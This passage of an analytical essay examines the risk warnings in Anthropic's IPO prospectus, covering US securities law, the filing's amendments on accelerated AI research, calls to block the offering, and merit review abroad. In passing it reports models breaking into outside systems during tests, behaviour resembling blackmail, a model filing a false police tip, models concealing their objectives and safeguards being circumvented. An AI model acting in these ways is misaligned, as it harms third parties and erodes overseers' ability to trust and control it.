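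State of AI was referring to this difficulty when it said that a warning of extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". The answer probably lies in disasters short of extinction. If there is also a 10% chance that an accident leads governments to restrict the training of new models, and this would cost Anthropic 30% of its value, the expected loss from those restrictions is $45 billion. That is three times the earlier figure, and it falls far more on Anthropic's shareholders than on people who own other assets. For an investor's purposes, the smaller disasters matter more, which helps explain why Anthropic wrote so much more about regulation and reputation than about extinction.

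An opposing lawyer could argue that the warning added nothing to the total mix of information available to investors. Direct Message News points out that Amodei signed a public statement in 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so buyers could already have known his view. That argument might succeed as a defence if someone sued over a missing warning. But it would be a reckless reason to leave the warning out, because Item 105 has no exception for well-known dangers, and judges often leave the question of what investors understood until trial.

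### What a warning is worth in court

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not breach the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements just by keeping silent, though it can by telling a half-truth. The Court contrasted that rule with section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets buyers sue if a registration statement leaves out a material fact that the law required. Item 105 is one source of those requirements, so leaving a material risk out of a prospectus is legally much riskier than leaving it out of a speech.

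Buyers suing under Section 11 also don't normally have to show that they read the prospectus, and they never have to show that anyone intended to mislead them. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the registration statement, the directors, the underwriters, and the accountants or other experts for the parts they certified. They can recover the fall in value from the price they paid, capped at the offer price, minus any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. In theory, the most buyers could recover is the roughly $93.5 billion that Anthropic's offering raised, including shares sold through the underwriters' option.

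All of these defendants except the company can plead due diligence, which requires a director or bank to show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was true and complete. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. The banks on the cover of Anthropic's *S-1*, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, therefore had their own reason to ask about anything alarming that the company's staff had said in public, and to want it in the document. By September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". State of AI said that a prospectus that played down the danger might carry more legal risk than a candid one, since a current employee's public statement would contradict it.

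In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements by companies that are already public. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels the forecast as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Congress excluded initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a company new to the market has no record of forecasts for investors to judge it by, and is strongly tempted to exaggerate. Anthropic can use the safe harbour for many of its later reports, but could not use it for the prospectus.

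It can still rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, known as "bespeaks caution". In a well-known example, the owners of the Trump Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sold $675 million of bonds in 1988 with a prospectus in which they said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay the interest. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the belief might prove wrong, including that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and was on a scale nobody had tried before. The judges added that warnings had to be substantive and tailored to the predictions they qualified, so a blanket statement that the investment was risky would not have been enough.

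The doctrine gives a company more protection when its warnings are specific. When Anthropic tells investors that it expects AI to accelerate science and economic growth, it is better protected if it has also described the particular ways AI could go wrong. Its sentence on existential risk accordingly lists misuse, replication, weaponisation and a high degree of autonomy, rather than saying only that AI may be dangerous. Research on older filings is consistent with this view. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied companies' warnings before and after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports. When the warnings were voluntary, companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits gave more of them, revised them more from year to year and made them easier to read.

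The warning protects Anthropic if shareholders sue after a serious accident, a new law or a public panic lowers the share price. It would not matter as a legal defence if the world ended, since nobody would be left to sue.

The defence also works only against investors. Someone injured by an AI system would sue on other grounds, such as negligence, and could use the prospectus to prove that the company knew of the danger. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's risk factors include a warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company concerned only with lawsuits would therefore have had to weigh protection from investors' claims against the risk of strengthening injured people's claims. The choice was probably easy for Anthropic, because its leaders had described the danger in public for years and one more admission added little to what an injured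 person could already quote.

### When "could" is misleading

A warning that something could happen is no legal defence if it has already happened. In 1996 a New York judge compared a company that gives such a warning to a hiker who tells a companion to watch for a ditch, knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. Two later rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made this point important to technology companies.

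In March 2018 staff at Google discovered that a bug in Google+, its social network, had let outside developers see private information from users' profiles for three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors warned that privacy failures *could* damage its business. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, the share price fell and shareholders sued. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the main part of the case go ahead, holding that a warning about what could happen may mislead investors when it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

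The court went further in 2023, in a case against Facebook. The company's annual report for 2016 had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could hurt its business. By then Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users. Facebook argued that the risk it had described was still only a risk, because the misuse had not yet hurt the business. The majority held that the warning was misleading whether or not the business had suffered yet, because investors could read it to mean that no serious misuse had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

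Both rulings decided only that a lawsuit could continue, and neither found the company liable. Other appeals courts have been more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit said that risk factors are about the future and do not tell readers what has or hasn't happened. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so its lawyers had to plan for the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule. They also had less room for error than Facebook's lawyers, because both Ninth Circuit cases arose under the antifraud rule, which requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, while section 11 does not.

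Anthropic used the past tense in several places where a careful lawyer would have insisted on it after the Alphabet ruling. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted by ABC News, and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities useful to people who want to build weapons. It also described the cyberattacks and the behaviour resembling blackmail as things that had already happened.

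The hard cases are the sentences where Anthropic kept the word "could", such as its warning of a risk that AI systems "could" act harmfully "independently and at scale without human intervention". Four of its models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. ABC News also reports that, according to police officials in Philadelphia, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July. A shareholder's lawyer would say that the risk had already occurred, because these were harmful actions without human intervention. Anthropic would reply that it had disclosed the break-ins a few pages away, that the models had been carrying out tasks people gave them, and that a handful of incidents is not harm "at scale". Anthropic's reply seems stronger, provided that its account of the incidents is complete.

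Anthropic might not be able to make a complete disclosure. It has warned that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and a company cannot describe misbehaviour that it has not noticed. If a statement in the prospectus were untrue because Anthropic had missed something, its honest failure to notice would be no defence under section 11. This gives some of the company's phrasing a legal purpose. When Anthropic wrote that it had "found no evidence" that the models in the break-ins had pursued goals of their own, it described only the result of its own inquiry, which would remain true even if later evidence showed that the models had done so.

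### The amendment of 10 November

Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. A sentence that was true in October could have become misleading by then. Companies therefore keep amending the document until it takes effect, and Anthropic's text on the speed of its own research shows how much can change in a few weeks.

In the version of 26 October, quoted by Carpenter, Anthropic told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development of AI "until after it has occurred". In the first amendment, a week later, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its safety policy sets for accelerated progress. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research"), reports that Anthropic based this forecast on internal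 estimates and on what it expected of future models. It had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. It also told investors that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its own successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in control.

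The second amendment followed on 10 November, five days after METR, an outside evaluator, had published its own estimate of the speed-up. This time Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In just over two weeks, the company had gone from thinking it might notice this development only in hindsight, to expecting it soon, to formally recognising it. If it had left "may imminently meet" in the document after making the determination, it would have described as a possibility what it already treated as a fact, which is much the same thing that got Alphabet into trouble.

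Anthropic said it based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This kept the prospectus consistent with the company's safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before. In that report, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both documents can be true, because the safety report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

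The qualification also fits the law on opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case about a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that a reasonable investor would expect to hear about how it reached the opinion. Anthropic stated that its judgment rested on expectation, which warned readers not to take it for a measurement. If it emerged that the company had measured such a speed-up before 18 November, a buyer could attack that statement too.

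Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, the day before the registration statement took effect. After listing, a public company must still report material changes to its risk factors every quarter. Alphabet's misleading statements were in quarterly reports like these.

### What the legal explanation leaves open

The legal view explains much of the wording. "Concerns have been raised" is a claim about what people have said, so it stays true however large or small the danger is. A statement such as "we believe there is a 10% chance of extinction" would lead readers to ask who "we" are and how they worked it out, and people at Anthropic give different figures. But "concerns have been raised" can become a half-truth if most of the leadership shares the concern.

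This view also explains much of the risk section's length. Adding a warning costs a company almost nothing and may one day defeat a lawsuit, while omitting one could cost billions, so lawyers and banks rarely argue for cutting any. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. But courts can find a document misleading if it buries an important fact among trivial ones. Reporters found Anthropic's warning on the first day, so that is unlikely to become a problem here.

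If the law alone had produced the sentence about humanity, other developers of advanced AI should have written something like it. Much of Anthropic's wording is standard. Carpenter quotes its warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and the same words appear in Microsoft's annual report for 2018. Alphabet's report for that year warned that AI could "raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". Neither warning mentions anything close to extinction, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, signed the same 2023 statement as Amodei. Part of the difference may be legal, because annual reports get the benefit of the safe harbour and buyers cannot usually sue over them under section 11.

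SpaceX does not have that excuse, because it develops frontier AI models and went public five months before Anthropic under the same rules. By Ortutay's count, risk factors fill at most 15% of its prospectus, against 28% of Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 20%, close to Amodei's range. Yet Mills, writing months after the SpaceX filing, describes Anthropic as the first company to go to such existential extremes. SpaceX's lawyers could answer that under *Basic* courts should consider the whole of a company's activity, and that a business with rockets and satellites depends less on AI than Anthropic does. That is a fair reason to give AI less space, but it does less to explain why two chief executives with similar public fears signed such different documents, because a disaster on that scale would destroy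 a rocket company as well.

The most likely explanation is that the law set a minimum for what Anthropic had to disclose, and the company's own history raised that minimum. Anthropic has built its reputation on taking this danger seriously, and it recruits people who do. By the time it filed publicly in October, its chief executive and its head of alignment science had both publicly put a number on the risk. Leaving existential risk out would have contradicted them, and a vaguer phrase would have looked evasive. Securities law can explain why the prospectus had to say something close to what the company's people were already saying, but not why they were saying it. Mowshowitz thinks the company also wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible, which would account for the passage's brevity.

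OpenAI may offer a better comparison. In September, Semafor wondered how OpenAI's lawyers, at the firms Cooley and Wachtell, would handle the same problem in its own offering documents. They can now copy a precedent, as the title of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* implies. If OpenAI repeats the warning in nearly the same words, that will be weak evidence about what its leaders believe, because a company that omits a danger its competitor has disclosed has to explain why.

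## The dispute over whether the offering should have been refused

Some people think a company can give investors every warning the law requires and still be wrong to sell them shares. In the five weeks before Anthropic's listing, for reasons that only partly concerned human survival, New York City's chief financial officer asked the company to pause the offering, a senator demanded answers before it went ahead, and a policy researcher called on the SEC to block it.

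### Calls for a pause

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Amodei in mid-October. He oversees the pension funds of the city's teachers, police officers, firefighters and other workers. The funds hold $330 billion and cover more than 750,000 people, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the letter. Levine cited Anthropic's own public statements that the pace of development "may now exceed society’s capacity to understand and control the resulting systems". He warned that the share price could fall sharply if a catastrophic accident followed the listing, and said the company should therefore set up governance that matched the risk before going public. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he also wanted the company to resolve concerns about the pace of development.

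The city then held less than $10 million in Anthropic through private markets, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which cited CNBC's interview with Levine. That is about 0.003% of the pension money, so he was writing mainly on behalf of funds that might soon own much more. He needed no legal power to write. An investor who reads the warnings, dislikes them and asks for better terms is doing roughly what Congress intended in 1933.

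By 16 October Anthropic had contacted Levine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). On 15 October it had announced that METR, the outside evaluator, would get the same access to its systems as an employee. But Amodei had proposed outside auditors in September, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter achieved anything. On 2 November Levine repeated his warning and also objected to weak shareholder rights, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

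Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after the public filing. Yang Liang (2026) summarises her letter in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* ("Anthropic questioned twice in one day"). She asked whether the company's safety controls were keeping up with its models, and how going public would affect the dangers it had disclosed. She also asked about the spending commitments Anthropic cannot cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. Some large technology companies own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models to their own customers. If much of the growth came through them, it would be weaker evidence of demand from other customers.

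Warren wanted answers by 3 November, more than two weeks before trading began. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. As a senator in the minority, Warren could not compel one, and Yang Liang found no sign that her letter had changed the timetable. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) reported in its headline her fear that the company could leave "Americans Holding the Bag". On the day of the listing, she and other critics were still warning of risks to the global financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026).

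Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, also wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on 27 October. They asked for a list, by 11 November, of incidents in which models had escaped control or people had bypassed the models' safeguards. They also asked to be told of any later incident within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. Their letter was about the industry's safety, and they would have had the same reason to send it if Anthropic had stayed private.

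Republicans also objected, though at least one had nearly the opposite complaint. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early October Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before the offering and called his comments "panic-inducing". *全球最大“科技邪教”上市了* ("The world's biggest 'tech cult' has gone public"; 虎嗅网, 2026), a hostile Chinese commentary, reports that senators of both parties questioned tying the public's savings to a catastrophic risk.

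Other critics assumed the listing would go ahead and asked what should accompany it. In *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic's IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, asked four policy experts which one change would most improve Anthropic's accountability. They suggested changing the company's structure, its duties as a public benefit corporation, or its ownership, with the public holding a stake as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. The SEC could not have required any of these changes as a condition of registration.

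### Scherer's case against the accounts

Matt Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called for the offering to be refused outright. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026), published on 2 November, he based his argument on the company's finances. Anthropic had about $895 billion of spending commitments, many running into the 2030s. It owed at least $582 billion of this to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft for computing power and could not cancel it. It had $96 billion in cash. The commitments equalled about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year.

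Scherer doubted that sales would grow fast enough. He argued that businesses were reluctant to pay for ever more expensive models and that competitors could quickly copy whatever worked. The 2026 results were also unaudited. If the company listed and then failed to pay its bills, the losses would fall on workers, small investors and people saving for retirement.

*Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026), dated 20 October, makes the legal part of the argument. Scherer declined to discuss whether Anthropic's statements about dangerous AI were sincere. He wrote that the public had good reason to distrust the company's financial information, and that this gave the SEC "a clear legal basis" to block the offering. The SEC power that fits this description is the stop order, which requires a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement.

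His evidence was mostly about figures that had reached the press. The main one was "run rate", which takes a recent period's revenue and multiplies it up to a full year. Anthropic announced a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, but a court filing later showed that it had taken in only about $5 billion over the previous three years combined. The gap looks damning, but a company growing this fast would show one anyway. Suppose that the run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 at a steady percentage rate:

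revenue for the year = ($9 billion − $1 billion) ÷ ln 9 ≈ $3.6 billion

That fits easily within $5 billion over three years. Scherer's complaint that run rates aren't comparable is stronger. Anthropic counts the full price of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Reporters who missed this difference overstated OpenAI's run rate by about $20 billion.

However misleading these numbers were, they were not in the registration statement, which Anthropic published six days after Scherer's first article. Leaking them might have broken a different rule, because US law restricts how a company may promote its shares before giving investors a prospectus. In 2004, the software company Salesforce had to postpone its offering after its chief executive cooperated with a newspaper profile. But the SEC would first have had to show that Anthropic was behind the leaks,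 and Scherer thought an investor or financier was the more likely source.

The filing also weakened Scherer's legal claim. He took the commitments in his November article from the footnotes of Anthropic's amended prospectus, so the company had not omitted them. The unaudited results for 2026 aren't a defect either, because the SEC's accounting rules require audited figures for past years but allow unaudited ones for a year still in progress. Listed companies need a full audit only once a year, although Scherer wrote that they release audited accounts every quarter.

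He could not point to a false or missing fact, so he could only argue that the shares were bad and dangerous to sell to the public. He may be right, but only a merit regulator could refuse the offering for that reason, and the SEC is not one.

A week later, in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (2026), Scherer wrote more directly that the offering would "transfer risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people". Some evidence supports this. Anthropic considered reserving up to 20% of the shares for individuals, and *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who called such money "less sensitive to price". But existing shareholders sold only about 2.4% of the shares in the main offering, so in November the early backers still held most of the risk. Scherer's point will be stronger if they sell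 heavily later.

### The case for leaving it to buyers

Investors sometimes refuse a bad offering without help, as an example in Scherer's own article shows. Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI chips, tried to list in October at a valuation of $30 billion, more than 500 times its annual revenue. Investors balked, and the offering collapsed. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of up to $2 trillion and settled for $1.5 trillion. No official had to decide what either company was worth. Officials have a poor reputation for making such judgments, largely because Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's shares when the company went public.

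The politics of 2026 are a stronger reason to oppose a power to refuse. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon had at one point labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. It had also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. In June, during another standoff with the administration, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again".

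Anthropic told investors that it feared disproportionate government action. A merit power would have given the government another way to act against the company, a few weeks before the largest share sale in history. Officials might not have used the power to protect the public, either. An official who agreed with Moreno might have told Anthropic to tone down its warning.

Expertise is also a problem, since most of the SEC's reviewers are accountants and lawyers. The SEC could hire people who understand AI, as it already employs engineers to check what mining and oil companies claim about their reserves. But those engineers only check whether a company's figures are supportable, and leave others to decide whether a mine is safe for the people who live below it. AI specialists with the same job would have improved Anthropic's disclosure without deciding whether the company should train its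 next model. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defends this division of labour. She supports a "merit-neutral, materiality-centric disclosure framework" in a statement quoted in *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin.

These are good reasons not to have the SEC pick winners. They are weaker when the people at risk are not buying anything.

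### The words "public interest"

Someone who wanted the SEC to act for those people would need a basis in the statute. The most promising is section 8(a), under which the SEC considers "the public interest and the protection of investors" when it decides whether to let a registration statement take effect early. The argument would be that because Congress named both, the public interest must include more than protecting investors, and the public's survival is the clearest example.

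The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked the commission to ban employment discrimination by the electricity and gas companies it regulated. The commission's statutes also mentioned the public interest. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the phrase is "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and takes its meaning from the purposes of the law in which it appears. The commission could consider discrimination only so far as it affected the commission's own work, for instance by raising the costs that customers paid. By the same reasoning, the SEC may consider an AI disaster only for the harm it would do to Anthropic's investors.

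Environmental campaigners had a stronger argument than anyone has on AI, and they still lost. In 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) petitioned the SEC to make companies disclose much more about their environmental harm. It could rely on the National Environmental Policy Act, which required every federal agency to take the environment into account. After years of hearings, the SEC decided against a general requirement, partly because all shareholders would bear the cost while only a small group wanted the information. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in *NRDC v. SEC* (1979), reasoning that Congress had given the agency broad discretion over whether to require extra disclosure.

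People who want a more active SEC can quote the passage about discretion. But the NRDC asked only for disclosure, and it could not make the SEC require that disclosure even though a statute supported its request. No comparable statute requires federal agencies to consider existential risk from AI.

The SEC went furthest in March 2024, when its commissioners voted 3–2 to require most public companies to disclose material climate risks. Larger companies would also have had to report material greenhouse gas emissions. The Commission still said the rule was meant to inform investors, and took no position on how companies should manage climate risks. Opponents sued at once, and the rule has never taken effect. The Commission suspended it in April 2024, stopped defending it in March 2025, and proposed to repeal it on 29 May 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected a final vote later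 that year.

The SEC's reasons for repealing its climate disclosure rules matter more here than the rules themselves. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) says that public-interest considerations are "constraints on the exercise of authority, not sources of authority". *What the SEC’s Proposed Rescission of its Climate-Related Disclosure Rules Signals*, by Gerding, Hodgman and Hervey, explains that the agency now measures new disclosure rules against Schedule A, a list of 32 items that Congress wrote into the Securities Act, including the company's business, its directors' pay and its accounts. Anything the SEC adds must be "comparable to" these items. The SEC also argued that Congress would have to clearly authorise such an important step, and that the agency has no special expertise in climate science. It could make both arguments about AI in almost the same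 words.

Judges don't have to accept this account, because since 2024 they have decided what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency. The same rule would also make it harder for a later Commission to adopt a broader reading simply by announcing one.

If the narrow reading prevails, it could limit disclosure rules as well as refusal. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) warns that the SEC would find it harder to write new disclosure rules for emerging risks. Risk factors are not on Schedule A either, so the strictest form of this reading casts some doubt on the rule that made Anthropic write its warning. That rule would probably survive, because a risk to a company's business is easy to connect to its finances. A rule that made AI developers report dangers to the public would be much harder to defend.

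Even if a court accepted the broadest reading of "public interest", it would make little difference, because section 8 applies the phrase only to acceleration and doesn't make it a ground for a stop order. Without acceleration, Anthropic could have let its registration take effect on 30 November instead of 18 November. Another statute lets the SEC suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the agency can't keep renewing such a suspension for the same reason. Even using both powers fully, the SEC could have delayed Anthropic's offering by less than four weeks.

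### Singapore and China

Singapore regulates share offerings much as the United States does. It relied more on merit review until a committee recommended a move to disclosure in 1998. Companies now register a prospectus with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, and the cover carries a notice that MAS has not considered the merits of the shares. But unlike American law, Singapore's Securities and Futures Act also lets the regulator refuse to register a prospectus, or halt an offer later, on public interest grounds.

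It is unclear whether MAS would use the provision against a company like Anthropic. A Singapore court might also read the phrase in light of the Act's purpose, and Singapore's financial regulators have no more experience than American ones in judging whether an AI model is safe. But an official there who thought an offering endangered the public would at least have a provision to cite.

Before mainland China reformed its listing system, a committee at the China Securities Regulatory Commission voted on each company that wanted to list. A company generally needed three years of profits, a requirement Anthropic would have failed with its $104 billion net loss. From 2014, officials also informally capped the price of new shares at about 23 times earnings. The regulator sometimes suspended all new offerings to support share prices, once for more than a year.

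China moved to a registration system in stages, starting with a new Shanghai market for technology companies in 2019 and finishing with the main boards in February 2023. The stock exchanges are now meant to check disclosure and the regulator to register the result, but officials kept a good deal of control. The regulator slowed new listings in August 2023, and their number fell from more than 400 in 2022 to about 100 in 2024. A company's business must still fit national industrial policy, and the company must have committed no serious offences in the previous three years in areas that include public safety and public health. The second condition protects people who aren't investors, but because it deals with past offences, it would not exclude a company over a danger that has yet to cause harm.

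Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, is the best-known example of officials stopping an offering for reasons beyond the prospectus. In November 2020, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale of more than $34 billion, then the largest ever planned, two days before it was due. Regulators were preparing stricter rules for online lenders, and Ant's lending business had grown large enough to worry them about the banks that funded it. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had also publicly criticised the regulators ten days before the suspension. Outsiders still can't tell how much each of these reasons counted. People who wanted the SEC to stop Anthropic can cite the concern about the banks, while Ma's criticism supports those who fear what officials would do with such a power.

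### Whether merit review has worked

The best evidence in favour of the early American laws comes from Ashwini Agrawal's *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy and Performance* (2013). States passed their blue sky laws in different years, so Agrawal could compare companies in states that had just passed one with companies in states that had not. After a law passed, companies paid higher dividends, issued more shares, grew larger and performed better. This suggests that protecting investors helped honest companies raise money. But many of the laws combined merit review with licensing and penalties for fraud, and the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the changes.

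In *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* (2003), Paul Mahoney asked why states passed these laws between 1911 and 1931. He found support for the idea that small banks, which competed with share sellers for people's savings, helped bring about the strictest ones. If they did, merit review was partly meant to protect bankers.

China offers a larger and more recent test. *Dissecting the Long-Term Performance of the Chinese Stock Market* (2024), by Franklin Allen and colleagues, compared companies listed in mainland China with Chinese companies listed abroad and with companies in other countries from 2000 to 2018. The mainland companies, which had passed official review, gave their shareholders lower returns. They also generated less cash than similar Chinese companies that had never listed. The paper attributed this partly to flaws in how officials let companies on and off the exchanges, along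 with speculation and weak corporate governance.

Companies that could not get approval, or would not wait for it, often took over a small listed company and moved their own business into it. *Size and Value in China* (2019) found that 83% of these takeover targets came from the smallest 30% of the market. Buyers were paying so much for the listing itself, as well as the business, that the paper left these small companies out of its main measures. Official approval was being bought and sold, sometimes corruptly. In 2017 the regulator took 499 million yuan in fines and illegal profits from Feng Xiaoshu, a former member of the approval committee, who had secretly bought shares in companies before they listed.

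On this evidence, merit review has a mixed record even at protecting shareholders. China's courts, press and investors differ from America's, so an American merit regulator might do better. None of these researchers measured harm to people who owned no shares, because merit officials were not trying to prevent it.

### What a refusal would have changed

Anthropic did not need the offering to keep training models in November. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. (Scherer's lower figure of $96 billion probably counts only cash.) According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's contracts required it to pay $70.7 billion over the following twelve months, which it could have done without selling shares to the public.

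Anthropic could also have gone back to private investors. In May they had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, the figure Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) gave when the company submitted its draft. The shares Anthropic itself sold in the main offering raised about $79 billion, not much more than that private round. Seven of its suppliers and backers, led by Nvidia and Google with $10 billion each, also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the time of the listing. They might have paid less without a public market where they could sell later, but companies that sell Anthropic chips and computing power have their own reasons to keep it funded.

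A refusal would have hurt Anthropic more over time. Its commitments run to 2045 and exceed $900 billion, and private investors alone probably could not cover a large shortfall. Anthropic might then have had to sign fewer contracts and train smaller models. People who think AI development is moving too fast would welcome that, but it would have applied to only one company. Google pays for its models out of its other businesses, and SpaceX had already raised its $75 billion. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research, and that any slowdown has to be industry-wide. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but a securities regulator could not have slowed its rivals by refusing its offering.

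Outsiders would also have learned less if Anthropic had not gone public. A company that sells shares privately to wealthy investors and institutions does not have to file a prospectus, has no liability under section 11, and usually has no duty to update its risk factors every quarter. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but it chooses what goes into them, and shareholders can't sue over a report the way they can over a registration statement.

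A delay is easier to defend than a refusal. Anthropic told investors only on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, so buyers had nine days to consider this before trading began. The pause Levine wanted would have given them longer, and it would have given METR's staff more time to use their new access before the public bought shares.

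## The claims that the warning is marketing and that it says too little

A company can have a legal duty to print a warning and still gain from it. Bai and Shi write in their article that the more a company stresses that its technology might destroy the world, the more powerful and hard to pass up the technology can seem, so a risk warning may also attract attention and raise the company's valuation. They credit the idea to Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Other critics complain that Anthropic told investors too little about a danger that its own people describe much more starkly.

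### Newport's argument

Bai and Shi's term is 末日营销, "doomsday marketing". Newport's is "doom trolling", which he defined in a PBS interview as AI companies trying to convince customers that their products could one day cause massive devastation. He made the full case in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times essay of June 2026. The essay appeared four months before Anthropic published its prospectus, so he was writing about other warnings, chiefly an Anthropic report on AI that might design its own successors and escape human control.

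Newport sees only two explanations for such talk, and he calls both monstrous. The companies may really believe that they could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity. In that case, he argues, they must stop work at once and put all their resources into making their competitors stop too. Or they may not be very worried, and have other reasons for saying they are. They might want to "amplify the perceived power of their technology" while they prepare to sell shares, to attract engineers from a culture steeped in these fears, or to frighten governments into rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

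Marketing to investors is therefore one of several motives on one side of Newport's dilemma. He says only that companies "might" have this motive, and he gives no evidence that investors respond in this way.

In *Dear AI Companies*, a post on his website, he makes his best-known comparison. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. But that announcement would ruin sales, because a truck that catches fire is a worse truck. A warning can raise a product's value only if buyers think the danger and the usefulness have the same source. This is plausible for AI, because a system that could do a laboratory's research without human help would be valuable and frightening for the same reason. Anthropic's founders come close to making this point in their prospectus letter. Ortutay quotes their remark that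 "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

The founders wrote that letter to persuade people. The sentence about existential risk is a much poorer advertisement, since it isn't attributed to anyone in particular and appears among 93 pages of other risks. Investors did not seem excited by the subject either. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that cost money. His comment suggests that talk of extinction does not scare investors away, but it is not evidence that such talk attracts them.

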